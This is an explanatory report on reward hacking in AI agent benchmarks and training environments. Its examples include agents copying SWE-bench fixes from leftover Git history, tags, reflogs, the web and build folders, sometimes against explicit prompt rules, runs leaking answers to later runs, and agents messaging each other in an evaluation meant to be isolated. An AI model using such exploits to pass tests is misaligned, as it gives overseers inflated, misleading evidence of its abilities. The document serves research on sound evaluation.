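Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, gave the preliminary range for the AI CUDA Engineer when he told Nikkei Asia that the gain would be "closer to the 10% to 100% level", according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*.

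The gap between Li and colleagues' mean and median shows how much a few large results matter. Their best kernel scored 120, which alone adds almost 0.5 to the mean of 250 tasks. METR used a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes a root, so a single score of 120 among 250 would raise the average by only about 2%. But METR's figures are also biased upward, because it took the best of up to 300 attempts at each task and counted a failure as a speed-up of 1.

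Most of these comparisons also use plain PyTorch as the baseline, which an expert would optimise. When Li and colleagues compared their kernels with PyTorch versions that used CUDA Graphs, a standard way to reduce the time spent launching kernels, the median speed-up was 1.20 times.

Researchers disagree about which large speed-ups to count. One KernelBench task multiplies a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere except on its diagonal, by an ordinary matrix. The reference code builds the whole diagonal matrix and does a full multiplication. Multiplying each row of the ordinary matrix by the matching diagonal entry gives the same result and cuts the work by a factor equal to the number of rows. Sakana's announcement featured a 57-fold speed-up on this task, and Li and colleagues present their own 64-fold speed-up as a success. Lange and colleagues list the task as contaminated because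 the reference was needlessly slow.

Both positions are reasonable. The kernel is correct and really is that much faster, so it doesn't exploit the memory or the clock. But a programmer could get nearly the same gain by rewriting one line of PyTorch. The score therefore shows that the system noticed a wasteful calculation, but it is weak evidence that the system can write good GPU code.

On robust-kbench's own tasks, Lange and colleagues report speed-ups of up to 2.5 times for the forward pass, in which a network computes its output, and smaller ones for the backward pass used in training. Kernels for two simple operations became slower relative to PyTorch on input sizes that the search had not used, while a kernel for a more complex network block kept its advantage. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* looks for the same weakness in thousands of attempts by three frontier models,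 by scoring their code on tasks that the agents could not see.

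## Incomplete rollback: code repositories that still contain the future fix

Designers create some coding tasks by returning a real software project to an earlier date. Often they restore the files but leave the project's later history in place. That history contains the correct answer, so a coding agent can pass by copying it, much as a GPU kernel can pass a test by returning an answer that an earlier program left in memory.

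### How the tasks are made

SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark of this kind, contains 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. People report bugs in these projects in posts called issues. A programmer with a solution submits a pull request, a set of changes that the project's maintainers can merge into the code. Each task comes from a pull request that dealt with an issue and also changed the project's tests.

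Each task gives the agent the project as it stood just before the pull request that fixed an issue, along with the text of that issue. After the agent has edited the code, the grader runs tests that fail on the old code and pass once the real fix is in place. Tasks are easy to make this way because programmers have already written the issue, the fix and the tests. Designers of training environments use the same method on other projects. But it also means every task has a known solution, usually a public one.

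Each task comes as a Docker image, a packaged copy of a small computer system with the project installed. Epoch AI, a research organisation, says the images' build files are virtually identical and that two scripts do most of the building. A mistake in how those scripts prepare a repository can therefore affect thousands of tasks.

### Why the fix survives the reset

Most software projects keep their history in Git, a version-control program. A commit is a snapshot of the whole project, with a message from the programmer and a link to the commit before it. A branch is a name that points to the latest commit in a line of work and moves forward as programmers add more. A tag is a name that normally stays on one commit, such as a released version. Git also keeps a reflog, a local record of the commits each branch has pointed to.

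Suppose a project has four commits, A, B, C and D, and C fixes the bug. The designers clone (download) the whole project. Their copy has a main branch, a release tag, and a link to the original project, called a remote, with its own branch name, origin/main. The main branch, the tag and origin/main all point to D. The designers then reset the main branch to B.

The files now look as they did before the fix, but C and D are still on the disk. *Coding or Cheating?* explains that moving or deleting a name never deletes a commit. Git deletes a commit only when no name leads to it, and by default only after a grace period. Entries in the reflog count as names. The table shows what each step of cleaning leaves behind.

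| Step | What it removes | Where the fix can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Reset the main branch to B | The fix in the visible files | origin/main, tags, reflog, unnamed commits |
| Remove the remote | origin/main | Tags, reflog, unnamed commits |
| Delete later tags and branches | Ordinary names that lead to C or D | Reflog, unnamed commits |
| Clear the reflog | The record of past positions | Unnamed commits |
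| Delete unnamed commits | C and D themselves | Copies outside the history |

If a tag still leads to C, an agent can find and read it with two commands. The first lists every commit that any branch or tag leads to, and the agent can search the commit messages for words from the issue. The second shows the changes in the commit the agent picks. Finding commits that no branch or tag leads to takes more specialised commands, which Git also includes.

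A repository can leak a task's answer even if it contains no later commits. The designers of SWE-smith, a set of training tasks, put bugs into working code instead of restoring old bugs. *Avalon-M1* reports that they left each bug as an uncommitted change, so one Git command displayed the bug and another restored the correct code.

### The discovery in 2025

SWE-bench's designers had foreseen the problem and removed the remote, but that is only the second step in the table. In 2025, a blog post, *Claude 4 hacked SWE-bench by peeking at future commits*, and a GitHub issue by Jacob Kahn of Meta, *Repo State Loopholes During Agentic Evaluation*, described agents reading the history that remained. According to *Coding or Cheating?*, the agents had found the correct fix through future commits, tags and reflogs.

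Members of the SWE-bench team called it an ordinary bug and said they had thought their code hid the later history. One of them added that it seemed to affect only recent models, which was partly why nobody had noticed it sooner. NetHack's false Oracles went unnoticed for a similar reason.

The team then removed future history from its images and did more cleaning in early 2026, as Jain notes in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. But a repair like this doesn't change copies that people have already downloaded. Cursor, the coding tool company where Jain works, had been using images that were older than the repair.

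*Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) reports the same defect in Multi-SWE-bench and, to a lesser extent, in SWE-bench Multilingual, where the tags remained after the other branches were removed. The published SWE-PolyBench images did not contain the future fix, but anyone who rebuilt them using the build code would reintroduce it.

### Poolside's weekend jump

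Adams, Patankar and Martin work at Poolside, which trains and sells coding models. They found that a training run of their model Laguna M.1 had gained 20% over a weekend on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench. Its new score of about 64% would have put it first on the public leaderboard, ahead of much bigger models. The earlier score was about 44% if the gain was in percentage points, or about 53% if it was relative.

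The team became suspicious because the model had not improved similarly on other benchmarks. They found that the images still contained later Git history and that the agent was searching it for the fix. In one run, the agent searched all commits for the name of a function in its task, picked out the relevant commit and displayed the full change.

First place would have been good advertising, so Poolside had little to gain by reporting the problem, although the post also presents the company as a careful evaluator. The post doesn't establish how the model learned this behaviour. The training tasks may have had the same leak, or training may have made the model generally more persistent, so it searched more places.

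### What Cursor's numbers imply

Jain's study of the same problem at Cursor used two methods. For the first, another AI model read 731 runs of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro at Max, the model's highest effort setting. The auditing model saw the problem and everything the agent did, but not whether the run had passed. It judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. The agent found the fix on the public web in 57% of runs and in the Git history in 9%.

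For the second method, Jain reran the benchmark in a sealed environment. The harness deleted the Git history before the agent started, replaced it with a single commit, and restored the original only for scoring. It also blocked network access, except to a list of sites that supply software packages. Opus 4.8 Max's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score of Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than one percentage point.

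At first these results seem hard to reconcile, because the agent copied most of its successful fixes but lost only 14 points when it couldn't copy. We can work out why if we assume that the 731 runs are one attempt at each task and produced the 87.1% score:

- the agent fixed about 637 bugs, of which it copied about 401 fixes and worked out 236;
- it failed on the other 94;
- in the sealed environment it fixed about 534.

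If the agent could fix only the 236 bugs it had already fixed without copying, its sealed score would have been about 32%. If it fixed those 236 again and still failed on the 94, the remaining 298 sealed successes must be bugs whose fixes it had copied before, which is 74% of the 401. Even if it also fixed all 94 earlier failures, which is very unlikely, it could solve at least 204 of the bugs whose fixes it had copied, or just over half.

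So the agent mostly copied fixes that it didn't need to copy. The audit's 63% figure is the better evidence of how often the agent copies, but on its own it would lead readers to underestimate the model. The 14-point drop in the rerun is the better evidence of how much copying inflated the score.

Both figures have some error. The auditing model may have misclassified some runs, and the sealed environment may have blocked some legitimate research. The sealed environment may also have left a way to cheat, because package sites carry later releases of the same projects with the bug fixed. Jain adds that the size of the drop depends on the prompt, and that telling the model to keep working without stopping led to more attempts to find the fix.

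Jain published fuller results for SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages. The table gives a selection.

| Model and effort setting | Standard score (%) | Sealed score (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, max | 91.16 | 82.03 | 9.1 |
| Opus 4.8, low | 79.51 | 74.36 | 5.2 |
| Opus 4.6, max | 76.33 | 76.06 | 0.3 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15 | 71.60 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4, xhigh | 79.00 | 75.20 | 3.8 |
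| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 77.80 | 74.40 | 3.4 |

On the standard benchmark, Opus 4.8 leads Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points at maximum effort. In the sealed environment it leads by 6.0, so about 60% of the apparent progress between the two versions disappears. Sealing also moves Composer 2.5 from slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 to 3.6 points behind it.

Cursor has a commercial interest in these results, because it promotes its private benchmark, CursorBench, as a better alternative to public ones. But its own model, Composer, had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro, and Jain says the company doesn't treat Composer's standard score there as reliable. That makes the findings more credible than if only competitors' models had done badly.

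### From the history to the network

Removing the later Git history doesn't stop an agent from downloading the fix. General Reasoning, a company that trains models and develops software for running training environments, saw this during the training described in *Avalon-M1*. OpenSWE, one of the sets of coding tasks, came with the full Git history, and the team removed everything after the starting commit. In a later audit of 66 runs, the agent had downloaded the project or the pull request from GitHub in 24. Those 24 runs averaged a reward of 0.58, while the other 42 averaged 0.05.

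The average over all 66 runs was therefore about 0.24, and the runs that downloaded something accounted for about 87% of the total reward. The difference between 0.58 and 0.05 does not measure exactly how much searching online raised the reward, because the agents chose when to search. If they searched mainly when a bug was hard, the effect was even larger than the averages suggest. Most of the reward in this sample would have reinforced searching online.

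The same team found that network downloads accounted for 11 of the 19 perfect scores in another set, SWE-rebench V2. Blocking GitHub would not have been enough for the set's Go tasks, because the public service that supplies Go packages provides any later commit of a project, and copies of the project under other owners' names carry the same tags.

At Poolside, Adams and colleagues had a similar experience. After they pruned the history, agents tried to clone the projects from GitHub. The team blocked GitHub, which was awkward because the harness needed the site to install software. The agents then tried web archives, package sites and Bitbucket, another code-hosting site. Some of these attempts failed, and blocking GitHub helped on the SWE-bench family. But the team concluded that better benchmark design can't completely stop agents with network access from finding solutions, because someone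 will have published one somewhere.

The original fix is easier to hide from agents when the project is private. Superconductor, a company that sells benchmarks built from its customers' own code, tested agents on ten pull requests from its own codebase. Rajendhran reports in *Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench* that agents retrieved the original solution in 49 of 339 runs. They reused it directly in 32 of those runs, and read it and relied on it in the other 17. In 12 of the 49, the agent used GitHub's search or command-line tools.

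Superconductor then deleted the later history, including the reflog and unnamed commits, and blocked GitHub. When it repeated the runs, it found no sign of the solution in the agents' logs, and only two agents tried to fetch more history. The result probably differs from OpenSWE's because Superconductor closed both routes at once and its code had no public copies elsewhere.

### Copies left by the build

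A fix can also survive in files outside Git. Installing a Python project may create a second copy of its code in a build folder, a wheel (a package file), or a cache. If the designers then restore an older version of the main files or remove a feature, these copies don't change.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MACO-RL*, describe agents that used such copies during training at Huawei and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In CodeWorld, their set of tasks about adding features to existing projects, one agent copied the finished feature from a build folder into the folder where it was supposed to write it. On FeatureBench, a similar benchmark, an agent used the code from a parallel source folder and repaired the import errors this caused.

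In one early training run, agents exploited such copies in 12.33% of all CodeWorld runs, but in 42.84% of the runs that earned any reward. The ratio of runs that exploited a copy to runs that didn't was about 0.75 among rewarded runs and 0.14 among all runs, so a run that exploited a copy was about 5.3 times as likely to earn a reward as one that didn't.

Such a habit grows because of how training scores the agent's attempts. The agent attempts each task eight times, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the average of the other seven. If one attempt copies the answer and scores 1 while the other seven don't copy and score 0, the copying attempt gets a training signal of +1 and each of the others gets −1/7. If all eight succeed, every signal is zero. So training rewards copying most on tasks the agent can't otherwise solve.

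The way Zhang and colleagues choose tasks could make this worse. To focus on skills the agent is just acquiring, they most often sample tasks that it has recently solved about a quarter of the time. Their formula gives a task solved once in eight attempts about 80 times the weight of one solved every time. A leaky task that the agent solves only when it happens to find the answer would also get this high weight. The researchers removed the leaks they identified but don't report how much those leaks had affected what the agent learned.

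*MiMo-V2.6* (Xiaomi, 2026) describes similar cleaning. Xiaomi's team cut the Git history at the starting commit, deleted build logs, compiled files and leftover patches, cleaned caches, and blocked the network. The team then had a separate agent look for remaining leaks, and repeated the cleaning until that agent could find no successful exploit.

Xiaomi also released training tasks to the public. *Avalon-M1* reports, as part of a wider audit of training environments, that General Reasoning used a MiMo set of 2,698 coding tasks and found the solution still on the main branch in 519 of them (19%). The released tasks may not have gone through the same cleaning as those Xiaomi trained on. If they had, Xiaomi's search for exploits missed one of the easiest places to look. Huawei and Xiaomi both describe their leaks in papers that also promote their models' scores, so both have an interest in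 presenting the leaks as fixed.

Sometimes a leftover file only shows the agent that a fix exists. Jain describes a task based on a bug reported in 2019 in jq, a program for processing data. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq installed on the system. That copy was newer than the fix, so the bug didn't appear. The agent concluded that someone had already solved the problem and started looking for the solution.

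### Agents that search a clean repository

An agent that has the habit of looking for an existing fix may keep looking when there is none to find. Yuntao Gui tested this for *Coding or Cheating?* by running nine models three times on each of 20 tasks from the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. He removed all later history and blocked the network. The agents could read files and propose a fix but not edit anything.

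Excluding Opus 4.8, which Gui used as a baseline, the models tried to find existing answers on 18 of the 20 tasks. The two exceptions were simple changes, such as correcting an email address in a copyright notice. Agents usually worked on the problem first and searched for an answer when they got stuck. On a difficult Linux bug, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark and that the fix might still be in the repository. It looked for later branches and unnamed commits, tried the network, and searched the disk for another copy of the code, then stopped searching and wrote its own plan.

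Gui's counts probably include some ordinary work. His most serious category covers searches outside the repository, such as listing the computer's installed libraries, which programmers often do for good reasons. He accepts this explanation for one task about a build failure. Searching for unnamed commits is harder to explain this way.

Gui's result for Opus 4.8 is surprising given Cursor's audit, which found that the model had copied most of its successful fixes. Gui found only one pattern in its 60 runs, a check of installed packages on the build-failure task. The two studies used different tasks and prompts, and Gui's agents were only planning and had no tests to pass. His instructions or setup may also have given Opus less reason to try the web. Either way, Cursor's results are strong evidence against Gui's broader conclusion that recent Claude models no longer have the problem.

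Gui argues that models learn this behaviour in training environments that leak answers. The leaks at Huawei and in the released MiMo tasks make this plausible, but he didn't train any models to test it. A model could also have learned from ordinary programming data that old repositories often contain later fixes. Gui works at Logitly and found the behaviour while building environments for coding agents, so he may have a commercial interest in showing that existing environments are faulty.

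### Whether looking up a fix is cheating

An engineer asked to fix a bug in an old version of a program will probably check whether a newer version has already fixed it. Copying that fix is faster than writing a new one, and often safer, because other people have tested it. An agent that did the same for a customer would be doing a good job.

Most people who use SWE-bench, though, want its scores to predict how well an agent can fix bugs that nobody has fixed yet. A useful test is therefore whether the agent's method would still work on a new bug. Reading the project's earlier history would still work, and so would studying a similar problem. Adams and colleagues discuss a case where an agent had to write a program that renders an image and found a related one on its author's website. They say this can't be dismissed as cheating, because relating a problem to ones that others have solved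 is an important engineering skill. Downloading the pull request that fixed the bug fails the test, because a new bug has no such pull request.

A model may also have seen the fix during training and reproduce it without searching for anything. Gui counts this as honest work, since the model already has the knowledge when the run begins. But like downloading the fix, it fails the test because it wouldn't work on a bug that nobody has fixed yet. Sealing the environment doesn't prevent this, so even then a score may overstate how well an agent would do on new bugs.

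SWE-bench's designers tried to hide later commits, so an agent that reads them in the Git history is fairly clearly exploiting a defect in the environment. It is less clear whether an agent that uses the web is doing so when the designers left the network open and didn't tell it what it could use. Jain says that broad access can be appropriate in a test of how well agents use the resources around a project, as long as the people running the test explain what they are measuring.

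Poolside added a sentence to its prompts forbidding the agent from taking solutions from the web or from other branches and tags. In early tests on a model especially prone to copying, this reduced copying but did not end it, though the company gives no figures. An agent that copies despite such an instruction is breaking a rule, even if a human engineer would normally look up the answer.

The distinction matters to anyone who uses these scores to choose an agent. In Superconductor's benchmark, Grok 4.5 at its highest effort setting, running in Cursor, ranked first before the cleaning and eighth after it. Ten pull requests are too few for a precise ranking, and Rajendhran was writing for a company that sells such benchmarks. But a customer who wanted an agent for unsolved problems and chose the top-ranked one from the first list would have paid partly for its skill at finding existing solutions.

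## State that survives from one run to the next

An agent that finds the future fix in a repository copies the work of the project's own programmers. If the reset misses something, it can also copy an earlier attempt at the same task. Training and evaluation both assume that runs are independent, so that nothing that happens in one run changes the chances in another. If ρ(s₀) is the probability with which the designers want a run to start in state s₀, a correct reset gives

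P(s₀ | s_end) = ρ(s₀)

for every state s_end in which the previous run might have finished. When state leaks between runs, the start of a run depends on s_end, or on other runs that are going on at the same time.

### How one success can spread

Suppose an agent honestly solves a task in 20% of runs. The first successful run leaves its answer in a file, and every later run finds the file and copies it. Run k then fails only if none of the first k runs solves the task honestly, so its chance of success is 1 − 0.8ᵏ. That chance is 20% for the first run, 36% for the second and 89% for the tenth. The average over ten runs is 64%, more than three times the honest rate.

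For an honest success rate p and n runs in sequence, the average is

1 − (1 − p)(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) / (np).

| Honest success rate | Average over 3 runs | Average over 10 runs | Average over 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 10% | 57% |
| 20% | 35% | 64% | 96% |
| 50% | 71% | 90% | 99% |

A leak like this can reverse a ranking. An agent with a 2% success rate without the leak scores higher over 100 runs than an agent with a 20% rate does over three. Even if each later run has only a 50% chance of finding the file, the 20% agent averages 42% over ten runs.

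The leak does most damage to measures of how reliably an agent succeeds. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, distinguishes pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, from pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. The leak doesn't change pass@k, because there is nothing to copy until one run has succeeded on its own. But it raises pass^3 for the 20% agent from 0.8% to 20%, because once the first run succeeds, the next two copy it. Anthropic recommends pass^k for agents that deal with customers, who expect them to work every time.

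These figures assume that later runs copy only correct answers. If each run copied the one before it, right or wrong, all ten would repeat the result of the first. The average over many series would still be 20%, but each series would score either 0% or 100%. An agent has to tell good attempts from bad ones to gain from the leak, which a coding agent can often do by running the project's tests.

In training, a leak also gives credit to the wrong behaviour. Some algorithms compare each attempt at a task with the average of the other attempts in its group, as in the Huawei coding experiments. Suppose that in a sequence of eight attempts, the first two fail, the third solves the task, and the last five copy its answer. Each success, whether honest or copied, gets a training signal of 1 − 5/7, or about +0.29, so five-sixths of the positive signal goes to copying. If there had been no leak and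 the last five had failed, the honest solution would have received the only positive signal, +1.

### When runs fail together

Leftover state can also make an agent look worse than it is. An agent may fill the disk, use up a service's daily allowance or leave a program running that takes most of the memory. If an agent succeeds in 80% of runs in a working environment, but each run has a 10% chance of breaking the environment for all later runs, its success rate averages about 52% over ten consecutive runs.

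Such failures also make a result look more precise than it is. Suppose a team does 100 runs, ten on each of ten machines, and each machine has a 10% chance of having a full disk, which makes all its runs fail. The agent from the last example will average 72%. If the team treats the 100 runs as independent, it will calculate a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points. The true figure is about 8.5 points, which is what 28 independent runs would give.

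Anthropic says leftover files, cached data and exhausted resources cause correlated failures, and that results become unreliable when several runs fail because of the same environment limit. It recommends starting each run from a clean environment. Clean environments matter in training too, because an agent that fails because the disk is full gets a low reward for actions that might have been correct.

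### What a saved Atari game leaves out

Some algorithms need to return to the middle of a run as well as to its start. For example, a planner may save a game, try several moves from the same position, and restore the saved game after each. This works only if the saved state contains everything that affects what happens next.

The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) runs Atari games for agents to play. According to the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*, its reset command is separate from the original console's reset switch. This stops a player from restarting the game by pressing buttons, and also handles games that restart themselves after a while. After a run ends, the emulator does nothing until it receives the reset command.

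The rules for saving and loading have been less consistent. The *Arcade Learning Environment Technical Manual (v.0.6.0)* (Machado, Hausknecht and Bellemare, 2017) describes a system that puts each saved state on top of a stack. Loading restores the top state and removes it from the stack. An older system kept only one saved state but could load it any number of times. Suppose a planner saves position A, moves on, saves position B, and then loads twice to compare two moves from B. Under the old system, both moves start from B, but with the stack, the second starts from A. The planner then compares moves from different positions and gets no error message.

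ALE also adds randomness that the game itself lacks. By default, it ignores the agent's choice on 25% of frames and repeats the previous action. The Farama Foundation explains that the designers wanted to separate research on finding one good sequence of moves from research on agents that can cope with small disturbances. They chose 25% because it was the highest rate at which human testers noticed no delay.

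Computers usually produce this kind of chance with a random-number generator, a formula that turns a stored number into a sequence that looks random. The same stored number always gives the same sequence, so that number is part of the environment's state. But ALE's ordinary command for copying a game leaves the number out unless the user asks for it. *Atari Environments*, a documentation page for a Python interface to ALE, warns that restoring such a copy "will not give an identical environment" and points to a separate command that copies everything.

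Suppose an agent changes its action on each of ten frames after a restore. On any one frame, there is a 62.5% chance that the new action is ignored in both the original and restored runs or takes effect in both. The chance that the runs match in this way on all ten frames is just under 1%, so they will almost certainly differ even with the same position and the same choices.

Whether this is a defect depends on the purpose. A researcher who wants to replay a run exactly needs the generator's state to be restored, but a planner that is supposed to face real uncertainty should not have it. If every restored copy had the same generator state, the planner could discover by trial which of its future actions the emulator would ignore, then choose a sequence that works around them. For example, if a route depends on ten exact button presses, an agent without this information completes it in about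 5.6% of attempts. A planner that had found which presses would fail could time the others around them and score well by exploiting the saved state, even though the repeated actions were meant to prevent memorised sequences from working.

Sharing a random number generator can also let an agent affect its environment. Many C++ programs use the standard function rand, which draws every number from one shared sequence. The manual's example agent uses rand to pick its moves. If the environment used it too, each number the agent drew would change which numbers the environment got next, and an agent that could restart the sequence could influence the environment's random outcomes. Machado and colleagues say that ALE stopped using rand in version 0.5.0, which introduced random repeats, so an agent's random choices should not affect those repeats.

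Restoring an environment's state may not immediately restore what the agent sees. In a Stack Overflow question, *how to restore previous state to gym environment*, a user reports that after a restore, the picture of an Atari game did not update until the next action. This is only one user's experience, but if it happens, a planner that plays to the end of a game and then restores an earlier state would choose its first move from a picture of the end.

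### What a restored physics simulation leaves out

MuJoCo, the physics simulator behind the cartwheeling cheetah and the hide-and-seek game, lets users choose how much state to save. MuJoCo's *Simulation*, a chapter of its documentation, describes the choices. The three that matter most here are:

| Saved state | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Physics state | Positions, velocities, the internal state of motors or muscles, and any stored history of controls and sensor readings |
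| Full physics state | The clock and the state of any plug-ins |
| Integration state | Motor commands, outside forces and other user inputs, and the solver's starting values |

The solver's starting values are the easiest to overlook. MuJoCo finds the contact forces by repeatedly improving a guess, usually starting from the accelerations of the previous time step. The problem has only one best answer, so different starting guesses should lead to almost the same result. But the results can differ in their last digits, and in many physical systems such differences grow exponentially. If a difference of one part in a trillion doubled every ten steps, it would be as large as the motion itself after about 400 of the 1,000 steps in a run of the cheetah test.

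The difference can be large from the start if the solver stops before it reaches the best answer. According to MuJoCo, users sometimes limit the number of solver iterations in MJX, a version of the simulator for GPUs and similar chips. Whether the difference starts small or large, a restored run may not match the original. An agent would find this hard to exploit because it usually can't predict how a tiny error will affect the run. The mismatch mainly harms researchers, who may attribute a difference caused by the solver to a change in policy.

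Outside forces can leak between runs more directly, because MuJoCo never clears the forces that a user applies to a body and its full physics state does not include them. Suppose a harness saves this state, pushes a 10-kilogram robot forwards with a force of 20 newtons to test its balance, and then restores the state. The robot returns to its old position, but the push continues. Without friction, it would add 2 metres a second to the robot's speed every second, and a grader that rewards forward speed would reward the robot for the push. The documentation suggests leaving unused fields out of a saved state to save space, and gives these forces as an example of a large field that is often unused, but leaving them out is sensible only if the task doesn't include a push.

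A full reset clears the forces and the motor commands. But MuJoCo keeps its description of the robot and the floor in a separate data structure, which the reset doesn't change. If a designer edits this description to make the floor slippery for one run, the floor stays slippery until someone changes it back.

By default, MuJoCo also resets the simulation automatically whenever a position, velocity or acceleration becomes invalid or too large. The robot returns to its starting pose, and if the harness doesn't detect the reset, the run continues. An agent that is about to fall could in principle benefit from triggering such a reset, although MuJoCo's documentation reports no case of this.

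Comparing a restored state with the saved one doesn't reliably reveal whether anything was left out. *Restoring the MuJoCo State*, a guide for users of robot environments, shows how to restore a state, read it back and confirm that it equals the original. This check reads only the fields that the user chose to save, so the states can match even if the solver's starting values or the external forces differ. According to the guide, an exact replay also requires users to reset any random-number generators themselves.

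Running many environments at once makes this harder. ManiSkill, a simulator for robots that handle objects, can randomise the objects' shapes, positions and textures at each reset. ManiSkill's *Reproducibility and Random Number Generation* explains that one seed, the number that starts a random number generator, often determines the randomisation in every parallel environment. If 100 environments share a generator and each resets when its run ends, a robot that fails early triggers a reset that uses the next random numbers, which changes the objects the other 99 get. ManiSkill's remedies are to seed a batch of generators or to save the environment's state along with the recorded actions.

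### What language-model agents leave behind

An agent that writes software changes its environment more than one that plays Atari games, because it creates files, installs programs and may commit its work to Git. In some internal tests, Anthropic saw its model Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the Git history of previous trials. Removing the project's future commits before the first run, as one could for SWE-bench, would not have been enough, because each run could add new commits.

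Anthropic had little reason to invent a fault in how it tested its own model, so its account is good evidence that the leak can happen at a company with experienced test designers. Anthropic doesn't say how many runs were affected or how much the scores rose, and its account provides no estimate of how common such leaks are.

Tests on websites have more places where state can survive. WebArena, a benchmark for agents that use a web browser, checks some tasks in the site's database. Anthropic gives the example of checking that an order exists, not just that a confirmation page appeared. This is more reliable than reading the screen, just as counting crafting events would have been in Minecraft, but it depends more on state being reset between runs. Suppose the task is to order a particular kettle and the shop's database isn't reset. Once one run has placed the order, a grader that looks for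 any such order will pass every later run, even if the agent does nothing.

The same database can also make a correct agent fail. If the shop has three kettles in stock and the grader looks for a new order after each run, a perfect agent scores 30% over ten runs because the kettles sell out after the third. A changed password or a full shopping basket can also make a later task impossible. The order of the tasks then affects the score, so two teams that run the same agent on the same benchmark may get different results.

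Restoring the database before every run stops changes from carrying over to the next one, but it takes time. If a restore takes one minute, a benchmark of 1,000 tasks run one after another needs almost 17 extra hours, so a team may be tempted to restore the database only once, before the first task. In OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents control a whole computer, graders may check files, application settings, databases and parts of the screen. A reset has to cover all of these and anything else the agent can read.

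Resetting or deleting the test computer does not remove what an agent has posted on the public web. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) describes search-time contamination, in which search agents find a test question on a website together with its answer and copy the answer instead of working it out. The material was already online, so this is not evidence that one run helped another. But it means that an answer on a public page can be enough to spoil a test, and an agent that can post online could put one there.

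Runs can also affect each other while they are in progress. In August 2026, METR reported that agents in the OpenAI evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in had exchanged messages during the test, although they were supposed to be isolated.

### When a learner gains by changing later runs

Reading an answer left by an earlier run brings reward in the same run, so ordinary training strengthens this behaviour. When a run leaves an answer behind, the resulting reward goes to the later runs that use it. Leaving an answer can even reduce the credit a run gets for its own success if the training algorithm compares attempts within a group and other attempts in that group succeed by copying the answer.

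Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied when learners pick up this kind of long-term strategy anyway. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learner's inputs that its own behaviour causes. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the learner's performance. The incentive is hidden if the learner would not learn the behaviour more often than by chance, even with unlimited capacity and training, and revealed otherwise.

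Their reinforcement learning experiment is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent plays against its own previous action:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more now than cooperating but loses one point at the next step. An agent that always defects therefore gets −1/2 per step, while one that always cooperates gets 0. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor γ to zero, so the agent should maximise only its present reward and defect. If we think of each step as a separate run, cooperating means giving up some reward to give the next run a better start.

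With an ordinary learning algorithm, the agents almost always defected, as intended. The researchers then added population-based training, the method that produced the fastest cheetahs, and had it regularly replace the worst 20% of agents with copies of the best 20%. Large populations then often learned to cooperate, especially when replacements were frequent. The reward was the same, but an agent that had been cooperating was in a better state when the method compared scores, so it was more likely to survive and be copied.

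Krueger and colleagues propose two reasons why agents cooperated. First, selection can favour behaviour that increases reward over several steps, even when each agent learns only from the present one. Second, an agent that cooperates now has probably cooperated before and is benefiting from that, so selection can favour it. This correlation would explain why cooperation appeared even when selection took place after every step.

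They tested the second explanation with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, and no selection between agents. In three of five trainings, the agent still cooperated about 80–90% of the time. If both previous actions were equally common, its estimates would average 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating, and it would defect. But the agent mostly tries defecting just after it has defected, and cooperating just after it has cooperated. Its estimates therefore give too much weight to the rewards in those cases, which are −1/2 for defecting and 0 for cooperating. Setting γ to zero doesn't guarantee that a learner ignores its effect on later steps.

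Teams often select between agents without calling it population-based training, and in a leaky environment this can favour agents that leave answers behind. Suppose one agent solves a task in 20% of runs and leaves its answers in files that later runs can reuse, while another solves it in 22% and deletes its files. Over ten runs in sequence, the first averages 64% and the second 22%. A team that keeps the agent with the higher average will choose the first, even though no run was rewarded for leaving a file.

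Krueger and colleagues suggest a defence called context swapping. Several learners rotate through copies of the environment, so the improvements each learner makes benefit a different one. In the prisoner's dilemma, this brought cooperation close to its original low level, although small populations with very frequent selection still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Context swapping worked less well in a more complicated simulation, in which a system recommended news articles. Each recommendation increased a user's interest in the article's topic and changed how often similar users came back. Population-based training made the system's predictions more accurate, but it also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster, and context swapping did not prevent this. Recommendations changed users by design in this simulation, so the experiment is evidence about the effect of selection,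 not about how much real news services change their readers.

Context swapping also depends on separate learners that compete. If a single language model produces all the runs, the model that leaves an answer behind is also the one that benefits from it. The answer also stays in the environment, where any agent that can read it can copy it.

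## Graders that share files or processes with the agent

An agent that can change the files or programs the grader uses can pass without producing the right result. Suppose a task's correct output is 42 and the agent's program prints 17. The agent can pass by changing the grader's stored answer to 17 instead of fixing the program.

A grader's score depends on the agent's result and on other inputs, such as the expected answers, the test settings and the tools the grader runs. The designers treat these other inputs as fixed. In global-state pollution, the agent's actions change them as well, so the agent can raise its reward while its result stays wrong. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), a study of flaws in agent benchmarks, calls the underlying fault an isolation failure, in which the agent and the grader share an environment or even a process (a running program with its own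 memory).

### A program that deleted the answers

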